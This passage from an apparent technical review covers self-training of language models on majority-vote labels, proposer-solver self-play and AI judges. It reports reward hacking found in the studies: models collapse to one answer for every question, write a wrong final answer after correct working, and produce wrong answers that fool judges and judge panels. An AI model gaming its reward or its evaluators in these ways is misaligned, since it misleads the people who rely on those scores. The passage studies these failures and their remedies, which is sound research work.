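The method works surprisingly well at first, given how many votes are wrong. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B once with majority labels and once with the true answers. Each training step used 16 questions with 32 answers each. They repeated the comparison on three sets of problems: 12,000 from the MATH data set, 919 from past AIME competitions, and 17,398 mostly competition-level problems that the DAPO project collected. They then tested the models on other competition problems.

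Training on the majority answer roughly doubled the base model's score at its peak with all three training sets. With the MATH and AIME sets, its peak score matched that of training on true answers, within statistical uncertainty. With the harder DAPO set, the two methods improved at a similar rate for the first few hundred steps, but training on the majority answer eventually reached only about 75% of the final score from true answers. He et al. found the same early match with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which for a while did slightly better with majority answers than with true ones.

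Part of the explanation is that a wrong label can still produce correct rewards. Suppose the model answers a hard question eight times and the right answer is 12. Three samples give 20, one gives 12, and the other four give four different wrong numbers. The label is 20, the most common answer. The four other wrong answers don't match the label, so they get zero reward, as they would with the true label. Researchers call such cases *lucky hits*. Only four of the eight rewards are wrong, the three for 20 and the one for 12.

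Lucky hits depend on the wrong answers being scattered. If seven of the eight samples were 20 and one were the correct answer, 12, all eight rewards would be wrong. Early in training, a weak model's answers to hard questions often vary widely, so false labels do less harm than you would expect from their error rate. Sharpening removes this protection because it replaces the scattered answers with the leading one. Even with lucky hits, the model can still move towards the false answer. In the example with three 20s, the update makes the four other wrong answers less likely, but it also makes 12 less likely and 20 more likely.

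Any overall improvement must therefore come from how many questions affect one another. A training step combines the updates from a batch of questions. If the model drops a minus sign in one and misreads a diagram in another, the two errors push its parameters in unrelated directions. Sound methods, such as checking a result by substitution, recur across questions and push in a common direction. Hwang and colleagues cite Wilson and colleagues (2026), who explain that training on votes resembles training on true answers because inconsistent errors on different questions cancel out. This argument fails when the errors are consistent. A model that has learned a false formula will apply it wherever it seems relevant, and the resulting updates add up.

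He et al. tested how far a model can improve when nearly all its labels are false. They had Qwen3-1.7B-Base answer each DAPO problem 64 times and selected 32 problems on which the most frequent answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. Then they trained the model on those problems, using the majority answer among eight new attempts as the label at each step. The majority answer was right on only one or two problems in a few early steps, and on none after 100 steps. Agreement among the model's answers rose towards 100%, yet its scores improved on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

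Becoming more confident on the training problems apparently made the model more confident on other problems too, where its preferred answer was more often right. In a smaller experiment, again with entropy as the reward, He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems for which the highest-rewarded answer was mostly wrong. Each time, the trained model correctly answered two problems outside the training that it had previously got wrong. Such improvement seems to require that the preferences training strengthens on other problems are mostly correct, and that training does not change the model too much. With 32 problems the model changed little overall, whereas larger sets of problems led to collapse. These results are good evidence that a model can improve while training on false labels, but the improvement did not come from the labels themselves.

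In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured tolerance for wrong labels more directly. They took 2,048 training problems with known answers and replaced some of the answers with the wrong answer the model gave most often in 96 attempts at each problem. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models got worse once 50% or more were wrong, and so did a Qwen model on graph puzzles, which its earlier training had covered less. In mathematics, the Llama model earned almost the same training reward whether the labels were true or false, so it evidently learned the false answers about as easily as the true ones.

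The experiment used realistic mistakes, but its conditions were more favorable than TTRL's in two ways. Even at 70% corruption, 30% of the labels were guaranteed to be correct. The false labels also stayed fixed, so their number could not grow as the model changed. Shafayat and colleagues found that training throughout on labels from a single majority vote by the original model worked about as well as training on fresh votes and was far more stable.

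### When one answer spreads to every question

With fresh votes, a model can raise its reward without solving anything. It gets the maximum reward if it ends every solution with the same number, whatever the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy is optimal under the training rules, and their model learned to use it.

On the DAPO problems, test scores peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply. At the same time, the reward and a measure of how far the model had moved from its original state both jumped. After the collapse, the model produced strings of nearly random tokens, followed by the same final answer for almost every question. The run on the MATH problems also collapsed after more than two passes through the data. Training on true answers prevented this, because no single number is right for every question, and the model trained that way kept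 improving slowly.

Shafayat and colleagues suspect that collapse comes sooner on difficult problems because the model can become consistent more easily than it can solve them. The number of problems also matters. When they trained the same model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its accuracy levelled off without falling. The model soon gave the same answer each time it tried a problem, and the updates then stopped. On a large set, the model keeps meeting new questions on which its answers are divided, so training continues to reward a habit that produces agreement on all of them.

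The protections that make early training work also fail against such a habit. Once the answers no longer vary, there are no lucky hits, and because the same final answer earns a reward on every question, the updates reinforce each other instead of cancelling. Hwang and colleagues found a mild version of this effect in their multiple-choice experiments. When they trained 64 questions together, the initial favourite won on only 68% of them, compared with 83% without sharing, because training on the questions that settled first made the same letters more likely on others.

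Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, using the majority vote over 16 answers as the label. Accuracy improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, the model was asked how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water to obtain a given concentration. Its working reached the correct amount, 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0. Another question was about the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque against friction. The working contained the correct formula, the torque divided by the friction coefficient, but the final answer was again 0. Both answers received the full reward because all the samples agreed.

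The paper prints only these two outputs, so they illustrate the failure without showing how common it was. They show that the model could still derive the right results for the sucrose and wheel problems but had learned to write something else at the end. Someone who read only the final answers might wrongly conclude that it could no longer do the physics and chemistry.

He and colleagues looked for settings that would avoid collapse on large sets of problems. They compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's confidence, and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for drift and the number of samples. Performance eventually declined under nearly every combination. Voting was among the slowest to decline, and with the most stable settings it lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. One of the confidence rewards also led to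 ever shorter answers, and two led to repetitive text.

Whether training collapsed, and how quickly, depended heavily on the model. In experiments by He and colleagues, the share of rewards that matched those the true answers would have given fell almost to zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B. A share that low is possible only if nearly all the samples agree on a false answer. For a version of Qwen that had trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, the share stayed above 80% throughout. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B remained stable on mathematics with majority labels, while the models without specialised training in mathematics failed. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters improved under voting after training on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning, but the standard instruction-trained version did not.

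He et al. found that, across seven models, those that lasted longest when trained on majority answers also gained most from ordinary training with true answers. In both kinds of training, a model does better if it already reaches the right answer often enough for rewards to strengthen it. A weak start limits how much a model can learn from true answers, and in training on majority answers it also determines how many false answers the model will learn to repeat.

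## What happens to the labels when the model also chooses the questions?

Test-time reinforcement learning uses questions that people wrote, so nearly all of them have a right answer. When a model writes the questions, labels can also go wrong because the model may drift towards questions on which the most common answer, which becomes the label, is usually false, or towards questions that have no right answer.

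### What each side is rewarded for

R-Zero rewards its proposer most for an even split and its solver for agreement, but on hard questions, where agreement is below 50%, the two rewards rise together. If agreement rises from 30% to 50%, the solver's average reward rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the proposer's, before the repetition penalty, from 0.6 to 1. If agreement then rises to 70%, the solver's reward rises to 0.7 and the proposer's falls back to 0.6. The game is therefore not zero-sum. *J-Zero* similarly describes its own game as adversarial but not strictly zero-sum, because its proposer is trained to find tasks that the solver does badly on but also loses reward for repetitive or malformed ones.

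Neither of R-Zero's rewards depends on whether an answer is true. Suppose the proposer writes two questions. One is the earlier digit question, to which the solver answers 45 (correct) five times and 55 five times. The other asks for the third side of a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4, without specifying whether 4 is the longest side. The answer is √7 if it is and 5 if it isn't, and the solver gives each answer five times.

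Both questions have an agreement rate of one half, so both earn the proposer the full reward of 1 and enter the training data. A tie-break picks the labels. The digit question has an even chance of getting a correct label, and if it does, the solver learns something about counting. The triangle question has no correct label, so training on either answer teaches the solver to assume a fact that the question doesn't state.

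The incentive may even come to favour the triangle question. As the solver gets better at counting, it will answer 45 more consistently, and the digit question will stop earning the proposer a reward. An ambiguous question can divide even a solver that reasons perfectly, because both readings are defensible. Training will eventually settle the solver on one reading of this triangle, but the proposer can write other questions that leave out necessary information.

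The reward also fails in the opposite case, when the solver is consistently wrong. If all ten answers to the digit question are 55, the proposer earns nothing, just as it would for 2 + 2. Selvendran and Zhang (2026) argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* that one solver's uncertainty cannot distinguish an easy question from one that fits that solver's biases. They add a reward for disagreement between three solvers: a trained Qwen model at two sampling temperatures, and a Llama model. If both Qwen solvers answer 55 every time and Llama answers 45 every time, the disagreement score is 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the proposer now earns a reward for the question.

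The new method's solver scored 1.34 points higher than an R-Zero solver on competition mathematics and 0.6 points lower on grade-school problems. The comparison is hard to interpret because the R-Zero solver came from the first round and the new method ran one more. The labels still came from a majority vote, and an ambiguous question can split the votes of three models as easily as those of one.

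### How accurate the labels were

Huang and colleagues measured R-Zero's label accuracy in two experiments. In one, they took 200 filtered questions from each of the first three rounds and treated answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. By that standard, 79% of the labels were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. With 200 questions per round, each figure has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the overall fall is clear, but the drop from the second round to the third could be due to chance.

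In the same data, the labels chosen by vote were right more often than the model's individual answers. In the first round, the untrained base model did the voting, and its individual answers were right 48% of the time, 31 points less often than the labels. In the next two rounds, the solver's individual answers were right 53% and 45% of the time, 16 and 18 points less often than the labels. Because the solver is learning to match its own vote, this gap limits what it can learn in a round. The gap roughly halved after the first round, which fits the benchmark scores, where most of the gain also came in that round.

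In the other experiment, Google's Gemini supplied the reference answers. Huang and colleagues compared models of three sizes, as well as the variant in which one model with 4 billion parameters plays both roles. Each cell in the table gives the share of correct labels in that round, followed by the model's average score on mathematics benchmarks at the end of the round.

| Round | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 4 billion, one shared model |
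|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – / 16.8 | – / 32.7 | – / 42.6 | – / 42.6 |
| 1 | 70.6% / 27.4 | 69.4% / 39.2 | 71.0% / 48.1 | 63.4% / 47.3 |
| 2 | 53.4% / 27.2 | 55.2% / 39.2 | 56.2% / 48.4 | 46.6% / 47.0 |
| 3 | 50.8% / 25.1 | 52.2% / 37.0 | 48.8% / 49.1 | 32.6% / 45.6 |
| 4 | 44.0% / 25.2 | 45.2% / 38.3 | 42.2% / 46.5 | 33.8% / 43.9 |

Larger models did not produce noticeably more accurate labels. In every round, label accuracy for the three sizes was within four points, although their benchmark scores were far apart. This is probably because each proposer adjusts its questions to its own solver, so a stronger solver gets harder questions and makes about as many mistakes. When the proposer and solver shared one model, about two thirds of the labels were wrong by the third round, but the model still ended the fourth round slightly above its starting score.

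For the 4-billion-parameter model, Gemini's figures are lower than GPT-4o's by 8 points in the first round and 14 in the third. The experiments used different samples, but the graders may also have made different mistakes. Huang and colleagues assumed that GPT-4o was a perfect annotator, but it makes mistakes, especially on badly worded questions. A grader that has to answer the triangle question may well answer 5, and if the vote also produced 5, the label counts as correct. Accuracy fell substantially in both experiments, but the exact levels are uncertain.

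### Questions with no right answer

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked whether the model's questions were valid, meaning that they were complete and consistent and had an answer that a grader could check. They ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base for five rounds, sampled 200 questions from each round, and used GPT-5.6-Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, to judge them. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

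R-Zero's filter made the problem worse. Only 27.64% of the fifth-round questions it kept were valid. By these figures, an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass the filter as a valid one. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to remove ambiguous questions. It does remove a question that draws ten different answers, but the triangle question splits the solver between two answers, and the filter selects for that kind of split.

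*Questioning the Questions* gives the filter's range as 30% to 80% agreement, while *R-Zero* gives it as 30% to 70%. The wider range would also admit questions with eight matching answers out of ten. If those questions are valid more often than the rest, R-Zero's range would have let through an even larger share of invalid questions.

To see what was wrong with the questions, Li, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol annotate a larger set from the solver's training data. Among the 1,317 invalid questions it found, the faults were:

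| Fault | Share of invalid questions |
|---|---|
| Contradictory conditions | 28.9% |
| No solution | 27.5% |
| Ambiguity | 23.9% |
| Missing information | 13.7% |
| Poorly formed question | 5.5% |
| Other | 0.5% |

More than half of these questions were impossible as written, and a solver that has never learned to reject a question will usually produce a number anyway. On a test set with 176 invalid questions, solvers from R-Zero's ten rounds rejected only 10% to 26% of them, even though the prompt explicitly allowed rejection.

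Li, Huang and colleagues then tested whether invalid questions harm training. They built two data sets of 1,273 questions each, with 766 valid questions in common. The remaining 507 questions were invalid in one set. In the other set, GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired those 507 while changing their difficulty as little as possible. Models trained on the two sets did about equally well at first and then diverged. The final mathematics average was 49.91 with the repaired questions and 46.54 with the invalid ones, only 0.37 points above the untrained model's 46.17.

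This is the most direct evidence that bad questions hold the solver back, because 60% of the data was identical, but it doesn't show how they do so. A repaired question has a correct answer for the label to match, so the repairs may have helped by improving the labels. They also introduced the work of a much stronger model, which may itself have helped. Training on the 766 valid questions alone would help to show whether the invalid ones do damage or just add nothing.

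### Teaching the solver to reject bad questions

The remedy in *Questioning the Questions* is a system called R-Quest. Before self-play begins, the solver trains on 1,943 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol annotated, and learns to answer the valid ones and return the word "INVALID" for the others. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer or a correct rejection and a penalty of 0.5 for rejecting a valid question, which discourages it from rejecting everything.

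During self-play, the solver first judges each new question nine times. If more than half of the verdicts are "INVALID", the proposer's reward is 0.5 minus the share of "INVALID" verdicts. For the triangle question, seven rejections out of nine would give the proposer −0.28. If a question passes, the solver answers it ten times, and the proposer earns up to 0.5 depending on how evenly the answers split. The digit question, with its five-to-five split, would earn the full 0.5 unless it was a repeat. The check also removes bad questions from the solver's training data, and a tenth of that data comes from the original annotated set so that the solver keeps its ability to reject bad questions.

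R-Quest also checks for repetition. A frozen copy of the base model compares each question with eight others from the same batch, and the proposer gets no difficulty reward if any of the eight is the same kind of exercise. A question has a 43% chance of passing if its kind makes up 10% of the batch, and a 6% chance if its kind makes up 30%.

Over ten rounds, R-Zero's mathematics average peaked at 49.10 in round three and then fell to 34.60, more than 11 points below the untrained model. R-Quest reached its best score, 51.92, in the tenth round. Of the new questions R-Quest generated, 88% were valid in the first round and between 94.5% and 97.5% were valid from the fourth round on.

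These results have two caveats. GPT-5.6-Sol annotated the examples from which R-Quest learned to judge validity, and it also judged the validity of the new questions, so R-Quest may have learned some of the grader's mistakes. The final solver caught 86% of the invalid test questions, but its reported balanced accuracy of 72.93% implies that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. R-Quest can tolerate these rejections because the proposer can always write more questions, but the solver may disproportionately reject difficult questions that only look flawed.

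### Do wrong labels explain the decline?

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main reason models get worse, because they found no single level of label accuracy at which every model starts to decline. The smallest model peaked when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the largest was still improving at 48.8%.

That comparison exaggerates the difference because it uses the accuracy in each model's best round. In the rounds where scores clearly fell, accuracy was 50.8% for the smallest model, 52.2% for the middle one and 42.2% for the largest. Models may also differ in how many wrong labels they can tolerate, as Rahman and colleagues found when they compared Qwen with Llama. The lack of a shared threshold is therefore weak evidence that labels don't matter.

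In the fourth round, the middle model's score recovered from 37.0 to 38.3 even though its labels became less accurate, while the shared model's score fell by 1.7 points even though its label accuracy rose slightly. Both changes are small, and the table shows no repeated runs, but they suggest that something other than label accuracy also affects the scores.

Huang and colleagues suspect a loss of diversity. A model that trains only on its own output can amplify its biases and produce a narrower range of output over time. R-Zero's repetition penalty should prevent this, but it compares questions by their wording, so it can miss exercises of the same kind that are worded differently. *Questioning the Questions* reports that the five most common kinds of exercise made up 17% of R-Zero's training questions in the first round and 69% in the fifth. R-Zero's word comparison had split the most common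 kind into 22 groups. If a kind split into 22 equal groups filled 30% of a batch, the penalty would lower the reward for each of its questions by only about 0.014 instead of 0.3.

Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that the proposer also recycles questions from earlier rounds, which R-Zero's penalty does not cover. They had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar earlier ones. The share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% while the average penalty fell. Their system stores all earlier questions and compares questions by first converting each one into a short Python program. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits then counts as a repeat of one about cars and wheels if the same calculation solves both.

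With these changes, R-Diverse improved Qwen3-4B-Base for five rounds, to a mathematics average of 52.59, while R-Zero peaked at 49.1 and fell to 42.9. Without the memory of earlier questions, R-Diverse scored 49.62. It still takes its labels from a majority vote and doesn't check whether questions are valid, so greater variety alone apparently delayed the decline. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because when Li, Huang and colleagues rebuilt R-Diverse for their own comparison, its best score was 49.82, only 0.7 points above R-Zero's.

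### When the solver's progress misleads the proposer

Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, attribute part of the instability to training the two roles in turn. The proposer learns what is difficult for the current solver, but the solver then changes, and what the proposer has learned may no longer apply.

They show this with a model in which each question has a difficulty τ and the solver has an ability φ. The chance of a correct answer is

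σ(φ − τ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(φ − τ))

The solver's chance of answering correctly is one half when the question's difficulty equals the solver's ability, and there the proposer's reward is highest. Suppose the solver's ability is 0 and the proposer's questions have a difficulty of about 0.4. The solver gets 40% of them right, so the proposer's update lowers the difficulty to, say, 0.3, which would bring that solver closer to one half. Meanwhile the solver trains and its ability rises to 1. It would now have got 65% of the old questions right, which was already too many, and it gets 67% of the new ones right, so the update has moved its success rate further from one half.

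Fan and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the questions are tightly clustered between the solver's old ability and its new one, and the proposer takes a small enough step. The same holds in reverse if the solver gets worse. It can happen without random noise or a high learning rate.

The theorem explains why the difficulty of the questions might swing back and forth, but a fall in the solver's accuracy needs another cause. In the theorem's model, the solver's ability changes by a fixed amount whatever the questions are, and there are no labels that could be false, so nothing makes the solver worse. Even the argument about difficulty has limits. If the improved solver would still answer the questions correctly less than half the time, making them easier remains the right move. A proposer that has moved the wrong way can also correct itself, because R-Zero trains it again against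 each new solver.

Fan and colleagues looked for such swings in their own run of R-Zero. They tested the solver from each round on the questions from every round, using answers from the model DeepSeek-V3.2 as the reference. The third round's questions were harder than the second's, the fourth's were easier for every solver, and the fifth's were harder again. In a steady loop, each round's questions would be harder than the last for any solver.

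They also point out that solvers averaged only about 44% on the questions meant for them, below the target of 50%. This is weaker evidence because the proposer's target is 50% agreement with the vote. If some votes are wrong, true accuracy can be below 50% even when the proposer hits its target exactly.

DARC trains the proposer first, against a fixed solver, and then freezes it, so neither model has to adapt to changes in the other. The solver then trains on the resulting questions from easy to hard, with labels from a version of itself that can read a source document. Its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems rose throughout training. Because DARC changes the questions, the labels and the schedule together, this result can't show how much freezing the proposer contributed.

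### Harder questions, invalid questions and a moving target

Label accuracy can fall for different reasons, and each needs a different remedy. If the questions are becoming harder, they still have right answers, but voting selects them less often. If the questions are becoming invalid, voting can't produce a correct label. If the proposer is trying to match a solver that keeps changing, the questions' difficulty will suit the solver poorly, but the labels need not be less accurate for questions of a given difficulty.

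Testing one unchanging model on each round's questions isolates the change in their difficulty. R-Zero and R-Diverse both did this with 200 questions per round, using GPT-4o's answers as the reference.

| Questions from round | R-Zero: base model | R-Zero: solver after round 1 | R-Diverse: base model | R-Diverse: solver after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 59.0% | 47.5% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 53.0% | 44.0% | 50.5% |
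| 3 | 44.0% | 47.0% | 46.5% | 47.5% |
| 4 | – | – | 40.0% | 43.5% |
| 5 | – | – | 39.0% | 41.0% |

The questions got harder in both systems, though not in every round. R-Diverse's scores kept rising anyway, so harder questions are not enough to cause a decline. Some of the added difficulty in R-Zero's questions may also have little to do with mathematics. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* attributes it mainly to the questions getting longer. A model that hasn't changed will also have more answers marked wrong if more of the questions are invalid, because the grader's answer to an invalid question is arbitrary.

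A changing solver is not enough to cause large swings or collapse either. R-Diverse also trains its proposer against a solver that keeps changing, but that solver got between 47% and 50.5% of the new questions right in each round, without the large swings that Fan and colleagues saw in R-Zero. R-Quest also has a changing solver, and it ran for ten rounds without collapsing.

The evidence that invalid questions do harm is stronger, because removing the check for them changed the outcome. When Li, Huang and colleagues ran R-Quest for ten rounds without its validity check, the model's scores collapsed late in training. When they removed the repetition check instead, scores declined only mildly and stayed above the untrained model's. Invalid questions therefore seem to do more harm than repetition in long runs, at least for this one 4-billion-parameter model.

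Invalid questions account for only some of the bad labels. Li, Huang and colleagues also measured how often the majority answer was right on valid questions alone. R-Zero and R-Quest started at similar levels, but by the tenth round R-Quest's majority answer was right 54.69% of the time and R-Zero's only 2.06%. Meanwhile, the share of valid questions in R-Zero's pool had partly recovered, from 39.5% in the fifth round to 49% in the tenth.

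Harder questions probably don't explain a figure this low, since the same solver still averaged 34.6% on benchmarks that include competition problems. Missing answers counted as wrong, so the solver may often have failed to give a usable answer. It may also have settled on wrong majority answers to the few kinds of exercise that its proposer kept repeating. In either case, the solver itself was damaged by then, and valid questions alone would not have given it correct labels.

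## What happens when a model judges answers instead of counting votes?

A majority vote works only when answers can match. Ten solutions to the digit question can agree on 45, but ten drafts of a resignation letter will all be different, so self-play systems often use a judge to score writing, advice and explanations. A judge can also help in mathematics when only one of ten answers is right, because it can reward that answer if it recognises it, whereas a vote would mark it wrong.

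The judge's score can serve directly as the reward in GRPO. The judge can also choose the preferred answer from each pair of answers to the same question. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then trains on these pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, had one 3-billion-parameter model act as proposer, solver and judge. Half of the solver's reward comes from the judge's score and half from correct formatting. The proposer's reward has three equal parts: the judge's rating of the question, one minus the average score of the solver's answers, and formatting. The judge earns a reward only for putting its score in the required format, so no part of the training rewards accurate verdicts. The paper still reports an average improvement of 4.54% across its benchmarks.

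### The gap between approval and accuracy

Suppose a share *a* of the solver's answers is right. The judge accepts a share *f* of the wrong answers (its false-positive rate) and rejects a share *m* of the right ones (its false-negative rate). Its pass rate, the share of all answers it accepts, is then:

pass rate = *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Subtracting the accuracy *a* from both sides gives the gap:

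pass rate − accuracy = (1 − *a*)*f* − *a* · *m*

Suppose 20 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. It accepts 19 right answers and 72 wrong ones, so the pass rate is 91% when the true accuracy is 20%. If 90 of the 100 answers were right, the same judge would pass about 95%, overstating accuracy by less than 5 points. The overstatement can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, 1 − *a*, because the judge can't accept more wrong answers than there are.

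A small gap doesn't mean the judge is good, since false positives and false negatives can cancel out. For training, the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers matters more. In the example, that difference is only 5 points, so right and wrong answers earn almost the same average reward.

### How self-play made wrong answers more convincing

Chenyu Zhou measured this gap on GSM8K word problems in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. The solver, Qwen3-4B, ran with its reasoning mode off and had to return only a final answer and a short explanation. This kept its accuracy at about 20% on problems it can mostly solve when allowed to reason. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them itself without seeing the correct answer. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

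Averaged over three training runs, the share of answers the judge accepted on 1,319 test questions rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, the judge could have become more lenient, so Zhou also had the original judge assess the new answers. On a sample of 128 questions, its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers themselves had evidently become more convincing. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than before, which rules out longer explanations as the reason.

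As a control, Zhou replaced the judge's verdict with an exact match to the known answer and kept the training method and data the same. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap barely changed. The inflated pass rate therefore came from the judge's reward, not from DPO.

On a related set of problems where the solver could reason normally, its accuracy was 84% before training, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but the solver gave far fewer of them. A solver can also have low accuracy without a handicap. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning normally, solved only 30% of a set of recent programming problems, and when it judged its own answers, the pass rate was 27.5 points too high before any training. The drift does not always occur. With Gemma-3-12B as both solver and judge, the pass rate rose in three of five training runs and stayed about the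 same in the other two.

### Why a panel of judges helps less than expected

One possible defence is to use several judges from different developers. Zhou had other models assess the answers the Qwen3-4B solver gave before and after self-play. The figures below come from one training run.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the solver's own model | 65.1% | 90.6% |
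| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Training against one judge made the wrong answers more acceptable to all the judges. The panel's 55% was the lowest of three training runs, which averaged 65%.

If the three judges' errors were independent, the panel's rate of accepting wrong answers would be the product of the judges' individual rates. That product is 24% before self-play and 47% afterwards, while the panel's actual rates were 44% and 55%. Shared errors therefore accounted for much of the panel's weakness before training. After training, each judge accepted wrong answers so often that the panel would have accepted nearly half of all wrong answers even if the judges' errors had been independent.

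A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between the errors of *k* judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a smaller loss, with ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

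Neither of these estimates involves a solver trained to win the panel's approval. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge that had no part in the training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

### What changes when a proposer writes the questions

GSM8K is a fixed set of questions written by people. The formula for the gap holds for any set of questions, but a proposer can keep the accuracy that goes into it low, even as the solver improves, by finding questions the solver does badly on. R-Zero's solver, for example, got only about half of its proposer's questions right. If a judge replaced the vote, accuracy that low would allow a gap of up to about 50 points.

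The proposer may also counteract some of the inflation. In *Multi-Agent Evolve*, it loses reward when the judge approves of the solver's answers, which should steer it away from questions on which convincing wrong answers score well. But it gains just as much reward when the judge rejects right answers. Suppose the judge accepts only 55 as the answer to the digit question, and the solver usually gives the right answer, 45. The solver's low scores give the proposer a high reward, and training pushes the solver towards 55. A proposer can also write questions with no right answer, like the one about the ambiguous triangle, for which any answer the judge accepts is a false positive. How these effects balance out is an open question.

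### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's original prompt already told the judge to solve the problem independently. With a stricter prompt, which told it to recompute the answer and reject the solver's if uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers after self-play. That rate fell to 1.2% when the judge could see the solver's answer but had to write down its own before comparing the two, and could accept the solver's only if they matched. Hiding the solver's answer completely gave about the same rate, and the judge still accepted 97% of right answers.

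Zhou then based the training reward on the verdicts of a judge that could not see the solver's answer. Over two rounds and three training runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented false credit, but the solver's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

False positives fall because a judge that reaches its answer independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake as the solver. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on the questions the solver got wrong. The Qwen3-4B judge solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at about 7%. Its measured false-positive rate was 1.2%, so most of its mistakes differed from the solver's. The recomputing judge's rate was 71.9%, far above that limit, so seeing the solver's answer must have influenced its own.

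The limit depends on which questions the judge gets wrong. Suppose the judge is wrong on 7 of 100 questions. If the solver is wrong on 80, the judge's error rate on those 80 is at most 9%. But if the solver is wrong on only 10, and those 10 include all 7 that the judge gets wrong, the judge's error rate on them is 70%. If the judge also makes the same mistakes as the solver on those 7, it accepts 7 of the solver's 10 wrong answers.

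Zhou's experiment was much closer to the favourable case, because a model that could reason was in effect checking one that couldn't. The same Qwen model got 21% of the problems right as the solver and 93% as the judge, a difference that written-out reasoning can plausibly explain. In the runs with a Gemma solver, the Qwen judge that solved each problem first had reasoning switched on and could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary scoring judge was limited to 256. Committing to an answer first may therefore have worked partly because that judge had more room to reason.

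In self-play, the solver and judge are more likely to have the same abilities. If they share weights and settings, a judge that can't see the solver's answer produces another sample from the solver. Suppose the model answers the digit question with 55 60% of the time and with 45 20% of the time. A judge that accepts answers matching its own will then accept a 55 60% of the time and a 45 20% of the time. Training on those verdicts favours 55, the wrong answer, much as a majority vote would.

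A judge from another developer may help, but its errors may still be correlated with the solver's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes when they share a developer or architecture, and when each is more accurate. A stronger judge should therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may match those of a strong solver.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the method with two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 as the programmer and Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. The programmer wrote eight Python programs per round for twelve rounds, and the two highest-scoring programs seeded the next round. The score combined the judge's verdict with results on visible tests, while hidden tests measured whether the programs were correct. The experiment trained no model, so it tests selection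 by a judge, not self-play.

One task was to merge intervals that touch or overlap. An ordinary judge praised a line of code that wrongly merged the interval from 1 to 2 with the one from 3 to 4. In two runs with this judge, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs got high scores but failed the hidden tests. When the judge had to write its own solution first, neither run had any such programs. On another task, reading durations from text, the judge's own solution was wrong, and writing it first raised the number of high-scoring failures from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75.

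The success on the interval task may have been partly luck. When Gozel had the same judge solve that task three times, it succeeded only once. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved it all three times, and as an ordinary judge it gave high scores to only four faulty programs. Gozel recommends first testing whether a judge can solve the tasks it will assess. In self-play, this can be tested only on sample problems with known answers, because the proposer's new questions have none.

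Zhou's programming experiment also shows that the judge needs to be competent. For each problem, the judge helped select one of 16 programs, and Zhou measured the gap between the selected programs' pass rate and their success on real tests. When an 8-billion-parameter judge committed to its own solution first, the gap fell from 0.378 to 0.227. Committing first raised the gap from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

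The method Zhou tested in self-play also needs a final answer that the judge can match exactly. It therefore works for the digit question but not for tasks like the resignation letter, where self-play systems most need judges.

### Training a verifier on the majority answer

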